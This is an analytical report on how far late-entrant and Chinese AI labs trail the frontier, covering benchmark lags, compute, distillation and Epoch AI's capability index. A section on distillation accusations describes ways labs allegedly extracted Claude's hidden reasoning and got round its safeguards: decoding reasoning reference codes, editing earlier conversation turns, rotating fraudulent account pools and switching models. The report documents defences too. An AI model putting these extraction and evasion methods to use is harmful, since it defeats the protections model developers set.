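Meta trailed at first, but its lag later shrank. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) shows the July update effectively tied with GPT-5.4, which was four months old. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) shows the August update about level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that in September the best version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, the same as Claude Fable 5, which had been out since early July at the latest.

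Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) quotes Wang describing the Muse Wonder models as competitive with the best in the world, but notes that outsiders had not yet tested them. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) then reported that the model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Opus 5.5 was not yet in the rankings on 2 September, so if Chen's list is complete, the lag was under six weeks.

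Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder, so scores from different months aren't comparable. Muse Spark's score, for example, fell from 52 in April to 43 by July. The gap to the leader on each date is a rougher but fairer guide. It was nine points in July, seven in August, four in September and two in October.

Meta's own research gives a reason to discount the September result. Its researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on tasks they had targeted late in training and on tasks they had not. When the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others, and Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger base model. If that is right, Muse Spark 1.3 was less generally capable than its benchmark scores suggested, and a bigger training run fixed part of the problem. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre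 that draws about a gigawatt.

Plentiful chips also help after training, because a developer can let a model work longer on each problem. Muse Spark 1.3's top setting used 62% more reasoning on GDPval than the standard one and scored higher. The main Muse Wonder model costs $6.95 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while the small Muse Ember scores within eight points of it for $0.14. Part of Meta's near-parity therefore comes from a model that is expensive to use.

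Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, and Meta has added only Muse Ember. By early December, the first public model from a leader to match Muse Wonder Full was two to three months old. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind, and Anthropic's unreleased models suggest the employee was right. Even so, Meta has stayed within about four months of the public frontier since April, which is better than xAI managed after Grok 4.

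### Entrants that never quite arrived

Inflection AI had experienced founders as well as money. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion, three times what Anthropic spent on compute that year, and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which the company said came close to GPT-4 using 40% of the training compute.

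By then GPT-4 was a year old, and Anthropic had released the stronger Claude 3 Opus three days earlier. Within two weeks Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff, and agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but brought in very little money. The company had shown it could get within a year of the frontier, but it had no obvious way to pay for the larger training runs needed to close the rest of the gap.

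Microsoft had little need for a frontier model of its own, because its investment in OpenAI gave it the right to use OpenAI's models. Their contract also restricted Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the two companies revised it in October 2025. In August 2025, Suleyman's new team released MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 H100s. xAI already had 200,000 GPUs in Memphis by then. MAI-1-preview entered Chatbot Arena in 13th place. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis compared Muse Spark 1.3 with its closest rivals, none of which came from Microsoft.

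Microsoft's researchers had more success with small models, but one of them, Phi-4, shows that benchmarks can understate how far a lab is behind. Phi-4, from December 2024, scores 131.2 on Epoch AI's index, more than Llama 3.1 405B, although Microsoft trained it with about a fortieth of the compute. That score put it only three months behind the leaders, but few people would have called it a frontier model. Microsoft had trained it largely on synthetic problems and textbook-like material, which tends to help more with exam questions than with other uses.

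Amazon entered late, releasing its first Nova models in December 2024. *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* (Goldman, 2024) describes the nearly two years before that, when people wondered whether Amazon would compete at all. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Nova Pro took 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of GPT-4's total. A year later, Amazon (2025) advertised the next generation on performance for the price rather than the highest scores. That same month it reorganized, putting AI models, chip design and quantum computing under one executive, Peter DeSantis, according to labindex's *Amazon*.

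DeSantis's new research team at Amazon released its first model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon had assembled the team eleven months earlier. According to Amazon (2026), Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). Ergo also scored slightly higher than both on AutomationBench-AA, but that means little because Meta's cheap Muse Ember matches Astra on the same test.

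Amazon then published a comparison that its own model loses, which few followers do. It built a coding test from real tasks in its own businesses and kept their data out of training. On this test Ergo scored 65.4%, Opus 5.5 85.3% and Astra 80.8%. Ergo has a small lead on DeepSWE but a 20-point deficit on these unseen tasks, which is about the clearest evidence available that familiar benchmarks make followers look stronger than they are. Because Amazon wrote the private test, any bias in it is probably towards Ergo.

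OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April, scored 55.3% on the same test, so Ergo has passed that month's frontier. Astra, out by September, is well ahead of Ergo. Ergo therefore lags the frontier by between two months and a little over seven. It scored 21.3% on Terminal-Bench Science, a harder test of scientific work, against Astra's 67.9%, which suggests that the lag is longer outside coding.

### Anthropic, which started late and put safety first

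Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they began with much of what the leader knew. They had trained a first version of Claude by 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back, partly because they worried about speeding up the race. Claude 2 came out in July 2023 and scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-4 had exceeded four months earlier, in March. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude 2 used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

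That September, Anthropic published a safety framework, the first from a major developer. Six months later it released Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI scored at 127.0, higher than any earlier model it has scored. Anthropic had reached the frontier in about three years, with much less money than OpenAI. Its cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic's case shows that a late entrant can reach the frontier without neglecting safety, but not that safety work helped. Its timetable is also of little use to a company starting today, because the $433 million it spent on compute in 2023 would have covered about four days at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, and few new companies can recruit a group of people who built the leader's best model.

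Anthropic also fell behind at times. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored slightly below a Google model released in March, and GPT-5 beat it by five points two days later. The four-month lag didn't hurt its business. Annualised revenue grew about tenfold in 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Many of its customers were programmers, who presumably valued something that counts for little in the index. The reverse could be true of Grok and Muse, whose index scores have usually been better than their reputation for long coding jobs.

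### The cases side by side

In this table, "near the frontier" means three months or less behind the best public model. The lags come from Epoch AI's scores where possible, and otherwise from Artificial Analysis or developers' own tests.

| Entrant | Start or restart | Compute or spending | First near-frontier release | Lag then | Lag at the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | $433 million on compute in 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | None | None (December 2026) |
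| xAI | March 2023 | About $20 billion of capital spending, January 2025 to March 2026 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 2 months | Behind again by November 2026, margin unknown |
| Meta, Llama | February 2023 | 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1–2 months | 19 months, just before Muse Spark |
| Meta, Muse | June to August 2025 | $14.3 billion for Scale AI, plus pay and data centres | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 2 months | 2–3 months (December 2026) |
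| Inflection | 2022 | $1.3 billion raised in June 2023 | None | – | About 12 months when most staff left (March 2024) |
| Microsoft | March 2024, with Suleyman's team | About 15,000 H100s for MAI-1-preview | None, leaving out Phi-4 | – | Unknown |
| Amazon | 2023, again around January 2026 | Undisclosed | Possibly Ergo, December 2026 | 2–7 months | 2–7 months (December 2026) |

Epoch AI's index places xAI closer to the leaders than the company's record of decline would suggest. Grok 4.20, from February 2026, scores 154.3, only weeks behind them. But the range for that score extends down to 148, which would mean a lag of six months, close to the seven months that other evidence indicates for March.

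Three of these six companies clearly got near the frontier, but the success rate among all late entrants is almost certainly lower, because a list of well-known cases leaves out most of the failures. Epoch AI's database includes many of them. Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained, dates from the same month as GPT-4 but scores 103.5 to GPT-4's 126. MosaicML's MPT-30B scores 99.9. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, reached 117.4 with Yi-34B in November 2023, and Databricks, which had bought MosaicML, tried again with DBRX in 2024.

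Most of these companies spent too little to show much about the effect of abundant compute. Falcon-40B, for example, was trained with roughly a ninetieth of GPT-4's compute. The French company Mistral is a fairer test. Its Large 2, released in July 2024, used about as much training compute as GPT-4 and was three and a half months behind the leaders. On Amazon's private coding test in December 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored 39.4%, below even the older Claude Opus 4.8. Failed efforts also tend to be absorbed by larger companies, as Inflection's was, which leaves outsiders with no further models to score. In 2024 Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, another well-funded start-up, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI.

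The count also depends on when it is made. In July 2025, when Grok 4 was leading and Llama 4 had recently disappointed, xAI would have looked like the successful late entrant and Meta like evidence that money is not enough. By April 2026 their positions had reversed. An explanation of the earlier gap based on company culture or Musk's management would have needed revision within nine months.

### What else the successful entrants had

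Compute still explains a good deal. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. xAI, which had the least, was also the furthest behind of the three the following spring. Epoch AI's essay on keeping up with the GPTs argues that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that better methods probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. None of the companies that got near the frontier had a compute disadvantage that large.

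Meta is the best evidence that compute is not enough. Within a year, it improved from Llama 4 to Muse Spark under the same owner and chief executive, and with the same source of money. Different people led and did the work, and they trained the models differently. Meta also gave frontier AI a larger share of its chips and started renting more from cloud companies in late 2025, so extra compute may explain some of the improvement. But Meta already had enough compute to make Llama 4 much better than it was.

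Hiring people who already know how to build frontier models looks close to essential. Anthropic and xAI started with such people, and Meta later hired them. The Epoch AI essay, published on 7 April 2026, said the results of Meta's hiring spree remained to be seen. Meta released Muse Spark the next day. Inflection also had such people, so having them does not guarantee success.

Inflection had no owner or other business that could fund it through a bad year. Meta's advertising profits covered the cost of twelve months without a new model, and Starlink similarly supported xAI. Anthropic relied on investors until its revenue grew sharply. A start-up whose first models are a year late usually can't raise the larger sum needed for the next ones, so it doesn't get the second attempt that let Meta recover.

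Microsoft and Amazon could easily have paid for several attempts to reach the frontier, but they seem to have lacked a strong reason to make them. Each could sell a leader's models to its customers and rent chips to the company that made them. Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, and at the end of 2025 its Indiana data centre was supplying Anthropic with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. Amazon had planned to rent chips to Anthropic from the start, whereas SpaceX did so after falling behind. Meta had no such partner, and after Llama 4 it had to either rebuild or depend on a competitor.

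There are too few cases to tell which of these factors matters most, but the last is the easiest to change. Microsoft has been free to pursue frontier models alone since its new contract with OpenAI. Amazon's rebuilt team took eleven months to produce a model that beats the previous generation of leading models on its private coding test.

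## Labs that kept close with much less compute

The entrants described so far had plenty of money or chips, so we can't tell from their records how much of their progress depended on compute. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, which makes GLM) and MiniMax are Chinese developers that have had far less computing power than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The best Chinese models have still stayed within several months of the frontier.

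### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax reported spending $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai reported $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's figure and 23 times Z.ai's. Z.ai's real total is somewhat higher, because its figure covers cloud fees but not hardware it owns.

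DeepSeek and Moonshot have published no such accounts. For DeepSeek, the best comparison is between single models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, from January 2025, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively guesses ten times that for OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's shortage of compute showed when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within 48 hours, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand was close to the limit of its cluster, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026).

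According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% in October 2025 and the Chinese share at 14%. The true gap may be smaller, because Chinese developers also smuggle American chips and rent them abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips the United States bans from sale to China. If those reports are right, some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese labs is due to unreported hardware.

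### Inventing better methods

According to Epoch AI's essay, a lab short of compute could keep up by inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than leaders do. If both gain equally, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

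The Chinese labs have invented methods of their own. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. It also devised GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades each answer against other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need the second network that older methods train alongside the model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that a new training algorithm for Kimi K3 made 20 trillion tokens of data as useful as 40 trillion. Moonshot also says that K3's design scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as that of K2, its model from a year earlier.

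Moonshot's gain of 2.5 times in a year looks more like keeping pace with the field than pulling ahead of it. Epoch AI's guess for the whole field was tenfold a year, with a range starting at twofold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Moonshot's covers the model's design and leaves out gains from better data.

Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favours the labs with more compute, and the record seems to support this, since OpenAI and Google produced most of the big advances, including reasoning models. It takes compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, help most in the largest runs. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A shortage of chips could still make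 poorer labs more inventive by pushing them towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a leader has more to lose because a failed gamble could ruin a run many times larger.

### Copying the leaders' methods

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other labs had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. OpenAI had kept most of the details secret, but other labs could see from o1 that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort.

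Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. It was also clearly less accurate, with an average score of 80.3% against AlphaFold 2's 90.2% on the same test.

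Copying is quick, but it gives labs with less compute little advantage over richer ones. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version of o1's method working about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, a rich lab made use of the announcement faster than anyone else. An internal version isn't a finished product, though, so the comparison with DeepSeek's four months is loose. The leading labs also learn from the others by reading their papers, studying their open-weight models and hiring their researchers, so DeepSeek's inventions are as available to Anthropic as to Moonshot.

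Copying also takes time. A lab that learned the full recipe on the day of a release might still need three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have used most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation favours followers, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from except its own unreleased ones. The follower sends many prompts to the stronger model, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce the same text. Strictly speaking, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. An outside customer normally sees only the finished text, but training on that text still helps a great deal.

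The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond tests expert science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
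| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them, its active parameters, for any single token. The table lists only active parameters for R1, so it understates how much smaller the student models were. The 14B model scored less than four points below R1 on MATH but over twelve points below it on GPQA Diamond. The smallest model scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME.

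Epoch AI also worked out how much pretraining compute the distilled models saved compared with ordinary models with the same scores. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. The gap between the two tests is suspiciously wide, probably because distillation saves far more compute when it passes on a narrow skill than when it passes on broad ability.

There is little evidence on how much compute distillation saves across broad abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its large ones, appear to have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse when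 a task depends on recalling facts. From examples like these, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks.

It doesn't replace the rest of training. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that to reason well in many settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, learning from its own trial and error. A follower therefore still has to build the tasks and pay for the runs.

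Overall, Epoch AI concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold, but that all three routes together probably don't close it. It holds this view tentatively and acknowledges that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the answer.

### What the Chinese labs are accused of

Anthropic began naming companies in February 2026, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* gives Anthropic's breakdown by company and adds that MiniMax switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*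 (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports much larger numbers by September.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
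| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |

Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, and said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The most valuable material is Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide by giving customers a reference code instead of the raw text. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Both companies also allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers and saved the exchanges. Alibaba and Z.ai are said to have used Claude in their research, Alibaba to help build reinforcement learning environments and Z.ai to grade its models' outputs.

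Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for restrictions on them, and outsiders can't check its account records. Still, the figures are specific enough to be believable. If an exchange holds around 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, Moonshot collected up to 230 billion tokens in three months, over 50 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Not all of it would have been training data, but a shortage of examples probably isn't holding these labs back.

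The US government went further than Anthropic. The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Its details don't support so strong a claim. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 and V3 came out months before either of those models. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but then the list doesn't show how DeepSeek made the models that first brought it close to the frontier. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

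The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, for comment on the June accusation at the time of *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied to the September advisory on behalf of the whole industry. It called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

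Moonshot is the exception. On 21 July Huang denied that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and US officials named Claude Fable 5 among them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several experts who also found the accusation unsupported.

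Xian's joke omits that Fable 5 had first launched 37 days before K3. That was far too short to train K3 from scratch, but it could be long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on a few billion tokens of Fable's output. It is unclear whether Moonshot did this. The agencies say it did, but in its own account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic mentions Claude Opus and not Fable. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

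### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot's K3 is the strongest challenge so far to Epoch AI's conclusion. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and was the largest open-weight model at release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, collects its results. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put it less than two months behind the frontier.

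K3 did less well on other tests. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no long-context tests and no serious math. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Using early results, scaling01 estimated K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, and its lag at four to five months. K3 also seems to have needed more parameters to beat Opus 4.8 than Opus itself has, which a remark by Cursor's chief executive suggests is around 1.5 trillion.

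A lag of about five months is roughly what Epoch AI's reasoning would predict. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model that arrives five months late needs about 2.6 times less compute (10^(5/12)). A lab with a tenfold compute disadvantage would then need distillation and other savings to cover a remaining factor of about four, which is close to Epoch AI's "several times". This is only a consistency check, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute it had, and the remaining factor could be anything from 2 to 7.5 across Epoch AI's range for the rate of progress.

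K3 may also have looked close because the leaders were holding back stronger models. scaling01 thinks this is the most likely explanation for the apparent catch-up, and adds that followers can train for the visible tests that make up the popular indexes. Some months before K3, Tang Jie of the Chinese lab Z.ai said that the gap with the United States might be widening.

Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers distilled the hacking skills of another American company's top model while preparing GLM-5.3. This suggests that they didn't expect to match those skills quickly on their own.

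### An entrant with chips and access

If a lab with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute can get within five months of them partly by copying, a company with as many chips as the leaders and the same access to their outputs should get closer, sooner. The distillation results for R1 support this, since larger student models kept more of the teacher's ability. An entrant with abundant compute can train a very large student and run the reinforcement learning that has to follow. Even Anthropic, which attributes much of China's progress to distillation, says a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

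Rich entrants have been willing to use distillation. Musk admitted under oath that xAI had partly relied on it. In July 2026 Meta and Microsoft signed a letter, published by Nvidia's chief executive, that defended distillation as an essential technique. The following month Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its use of distillation in training, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Meta could have distilled its own larger models, so this doesn't show that it distilled rivals' models.

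An American company can also get the leading models' outputs more easily. It can open ordinary business accounts, whereas a Chinese lab needs proxies and false identities, or it can buy a company like Cursor that already holds records of other developers' models at work. The leaders' terms of service forbid using outputs to build competing models, but the law behind those terms is weak. A Chinese intellectual property specialist cited by Caixin Global says that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that this is why the American companies have lobbied rather than sued. A lawsuit would be a more realistic threat to a company with assets in the United States, but it would probably take longer than a model generation.

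The results so far only partly fit the prediction. At their best, the rich entrants came closer to the frontier than K3. Grok 4 briefly led the Artificial Analysis index, and Muse Spark was about two months behind. But by March 2026 xAI's lag had grown to about seven months, which Just Security gives as the average Chinese lag since 2023, even though xAI had hundreds of thousands of chips and the Chinese labs had far fewer.

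Microsoft had both chips and access to OpenAI's models, yet MAI-1-preview fell well short of the frontier. Its contract with OpenAI partly explains this. Chips and model access seem to raise the best result an entrant can achieve, but the entrant is unlikely to achieve it without a research team able to use them. Distillation can't take a model past the one it learns from, so an entrant that relies on distillation will tend to get close to the leader but stay just behind.

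### What the leaders can withhold

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the public. The labs instead tried to distil Fable, Opus and smaller models, which Anthropic sells.

For the models they do sell, leaders can hide the reasoning and make stolen answers less useful. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting the model to reveal its hidden reasoning. The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, although this would sometimes spoil honest customers' work.

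These defenses have not held for long. One lab sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to try to extract Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool.

An attacker can also respond to safeguards by switching to a competitor's model. Z.ai gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because Fable's safeguards got in the way, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A leader that protects its products therefore gains little unless the other leaders, which compete for the same customers, also protect theirs.

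Anthropic argues that blocking both distillation and access to American chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but it doesn't say how much of that would come from blocking distillation alone. An American entrant would still have its chips, and everyone could still copy methods, as they did with o1 using only the product and some rumours.

Withholding a model also costs the leaders money, because they sell their models to pay for the next ones. But a company that withholds its strongest model can still use it for research, and its followers can't. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gain from this was perhaps noticeable, and expected it to grow within a few years. If METR's more recent estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, the gain is already large, and a leader's unreleased models could widen its lead over followers with as many chips.

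## Measured lags across many models

Company histories cover a handful of releases, and their lag figures rely on whatever comparison was available at the time. Researchers have also applied a single method to hundreds of models at once. Their lag estimates range from about two to ten months for roughly the same followers, and much of that spread comes from which tests they chose and how they converted scores into months.

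### From scores to months

The usual method is to plot the best score any leader has reached by each date and the follower's best score as two lines on a chart. The lag is the horizontal distance between them. The alternative is to divide the vertical distance, in points, by the number of points the frontier gains in a year.

SpaceXAI, for example, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 156.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached that level on 5 February, so the horizontal lag is 6.2 months. Claude Fable 5, the best public model in Epoch AI's August data, scored 6.3 points higher than Grok 4.6. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and dividing the gap by that rate gives a vertical lag of 5.4 months. The vertical lag is 7 months if measured from the fitted trend line, which was about two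 points above Fable 5 by August.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

Because no single benchmark suits both old and new models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many of them on one scale with a simple formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2.0 and α = 2, GPT-4o (C = 1.77) should score about 39% and GPT-5 (C = 2.65) about 79%.

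Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores matter little as long as enough models took both easier and harder tests, because those models' results show how the tests compare in difficulty. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues anchored it to WinoGrande, an old, easy benchmark. For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. One unit of C then equals about 24 ECI points.

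Ho and colleagues found that a model's ECI score predicts its METR time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). The time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. By their formula, a model 8 ECI points ahead has a time horizon about three and a half times as long. They fitted the formula to models from 2025 and earlier, so it may not hold for newer ones.

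The ECI's main weakness is that it reduces every ability to one number. Claude models do better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The ECI therefore probably underrates Claude as a coding tool.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that open-weight models are four months behind the frontier on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the leader's model in at least 5% of the refits. Epoch AI notes that the lag would be six months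 if the open model's central score had to be higher than the leader's.

The vertical gap over the same days averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The equivalent lag in months depends on the rate of progress in points per month.

| Frontier rate (ECI points a year) | Basis for the rate | Lag for 8 points | Lag for 7 to 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 16 months | 14–22 months |
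| 13.1 | Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year, converted | 7.3 months | 6.4–10.1 months |
| 14 | Reasoning models since September 2024 | 6.9 months | 6.0–9.4 months |
| 15 | All frontier models since April 2024 | 6.4 months | 5.6–8.8 months |
| 24 | Implied by "8 points, four months" | 4.0 months | 3.5–5.5 months |

At 15 points a year, the frontier takes 6.4 months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 15 × 12). A four-month lag would require a gain of 24 points a year, a rate nobody has measured over a long period. The estimates differ because the 5% tolerance shortens the lag in time but doesn't change the gap in points. With strict matching, the lag is six months, which implies a gain of 16 points a year. The frontier gained 6.6 points between the start of January and late May, or about 16.5 a year, which agrees with the strict match, so six months is a better summary of this measurement than four.

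An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, put the average open-weight lag since January 2023 at three months, or 7 points. Those figures imply progress of 28 points a year, so three months is probably too low as well.

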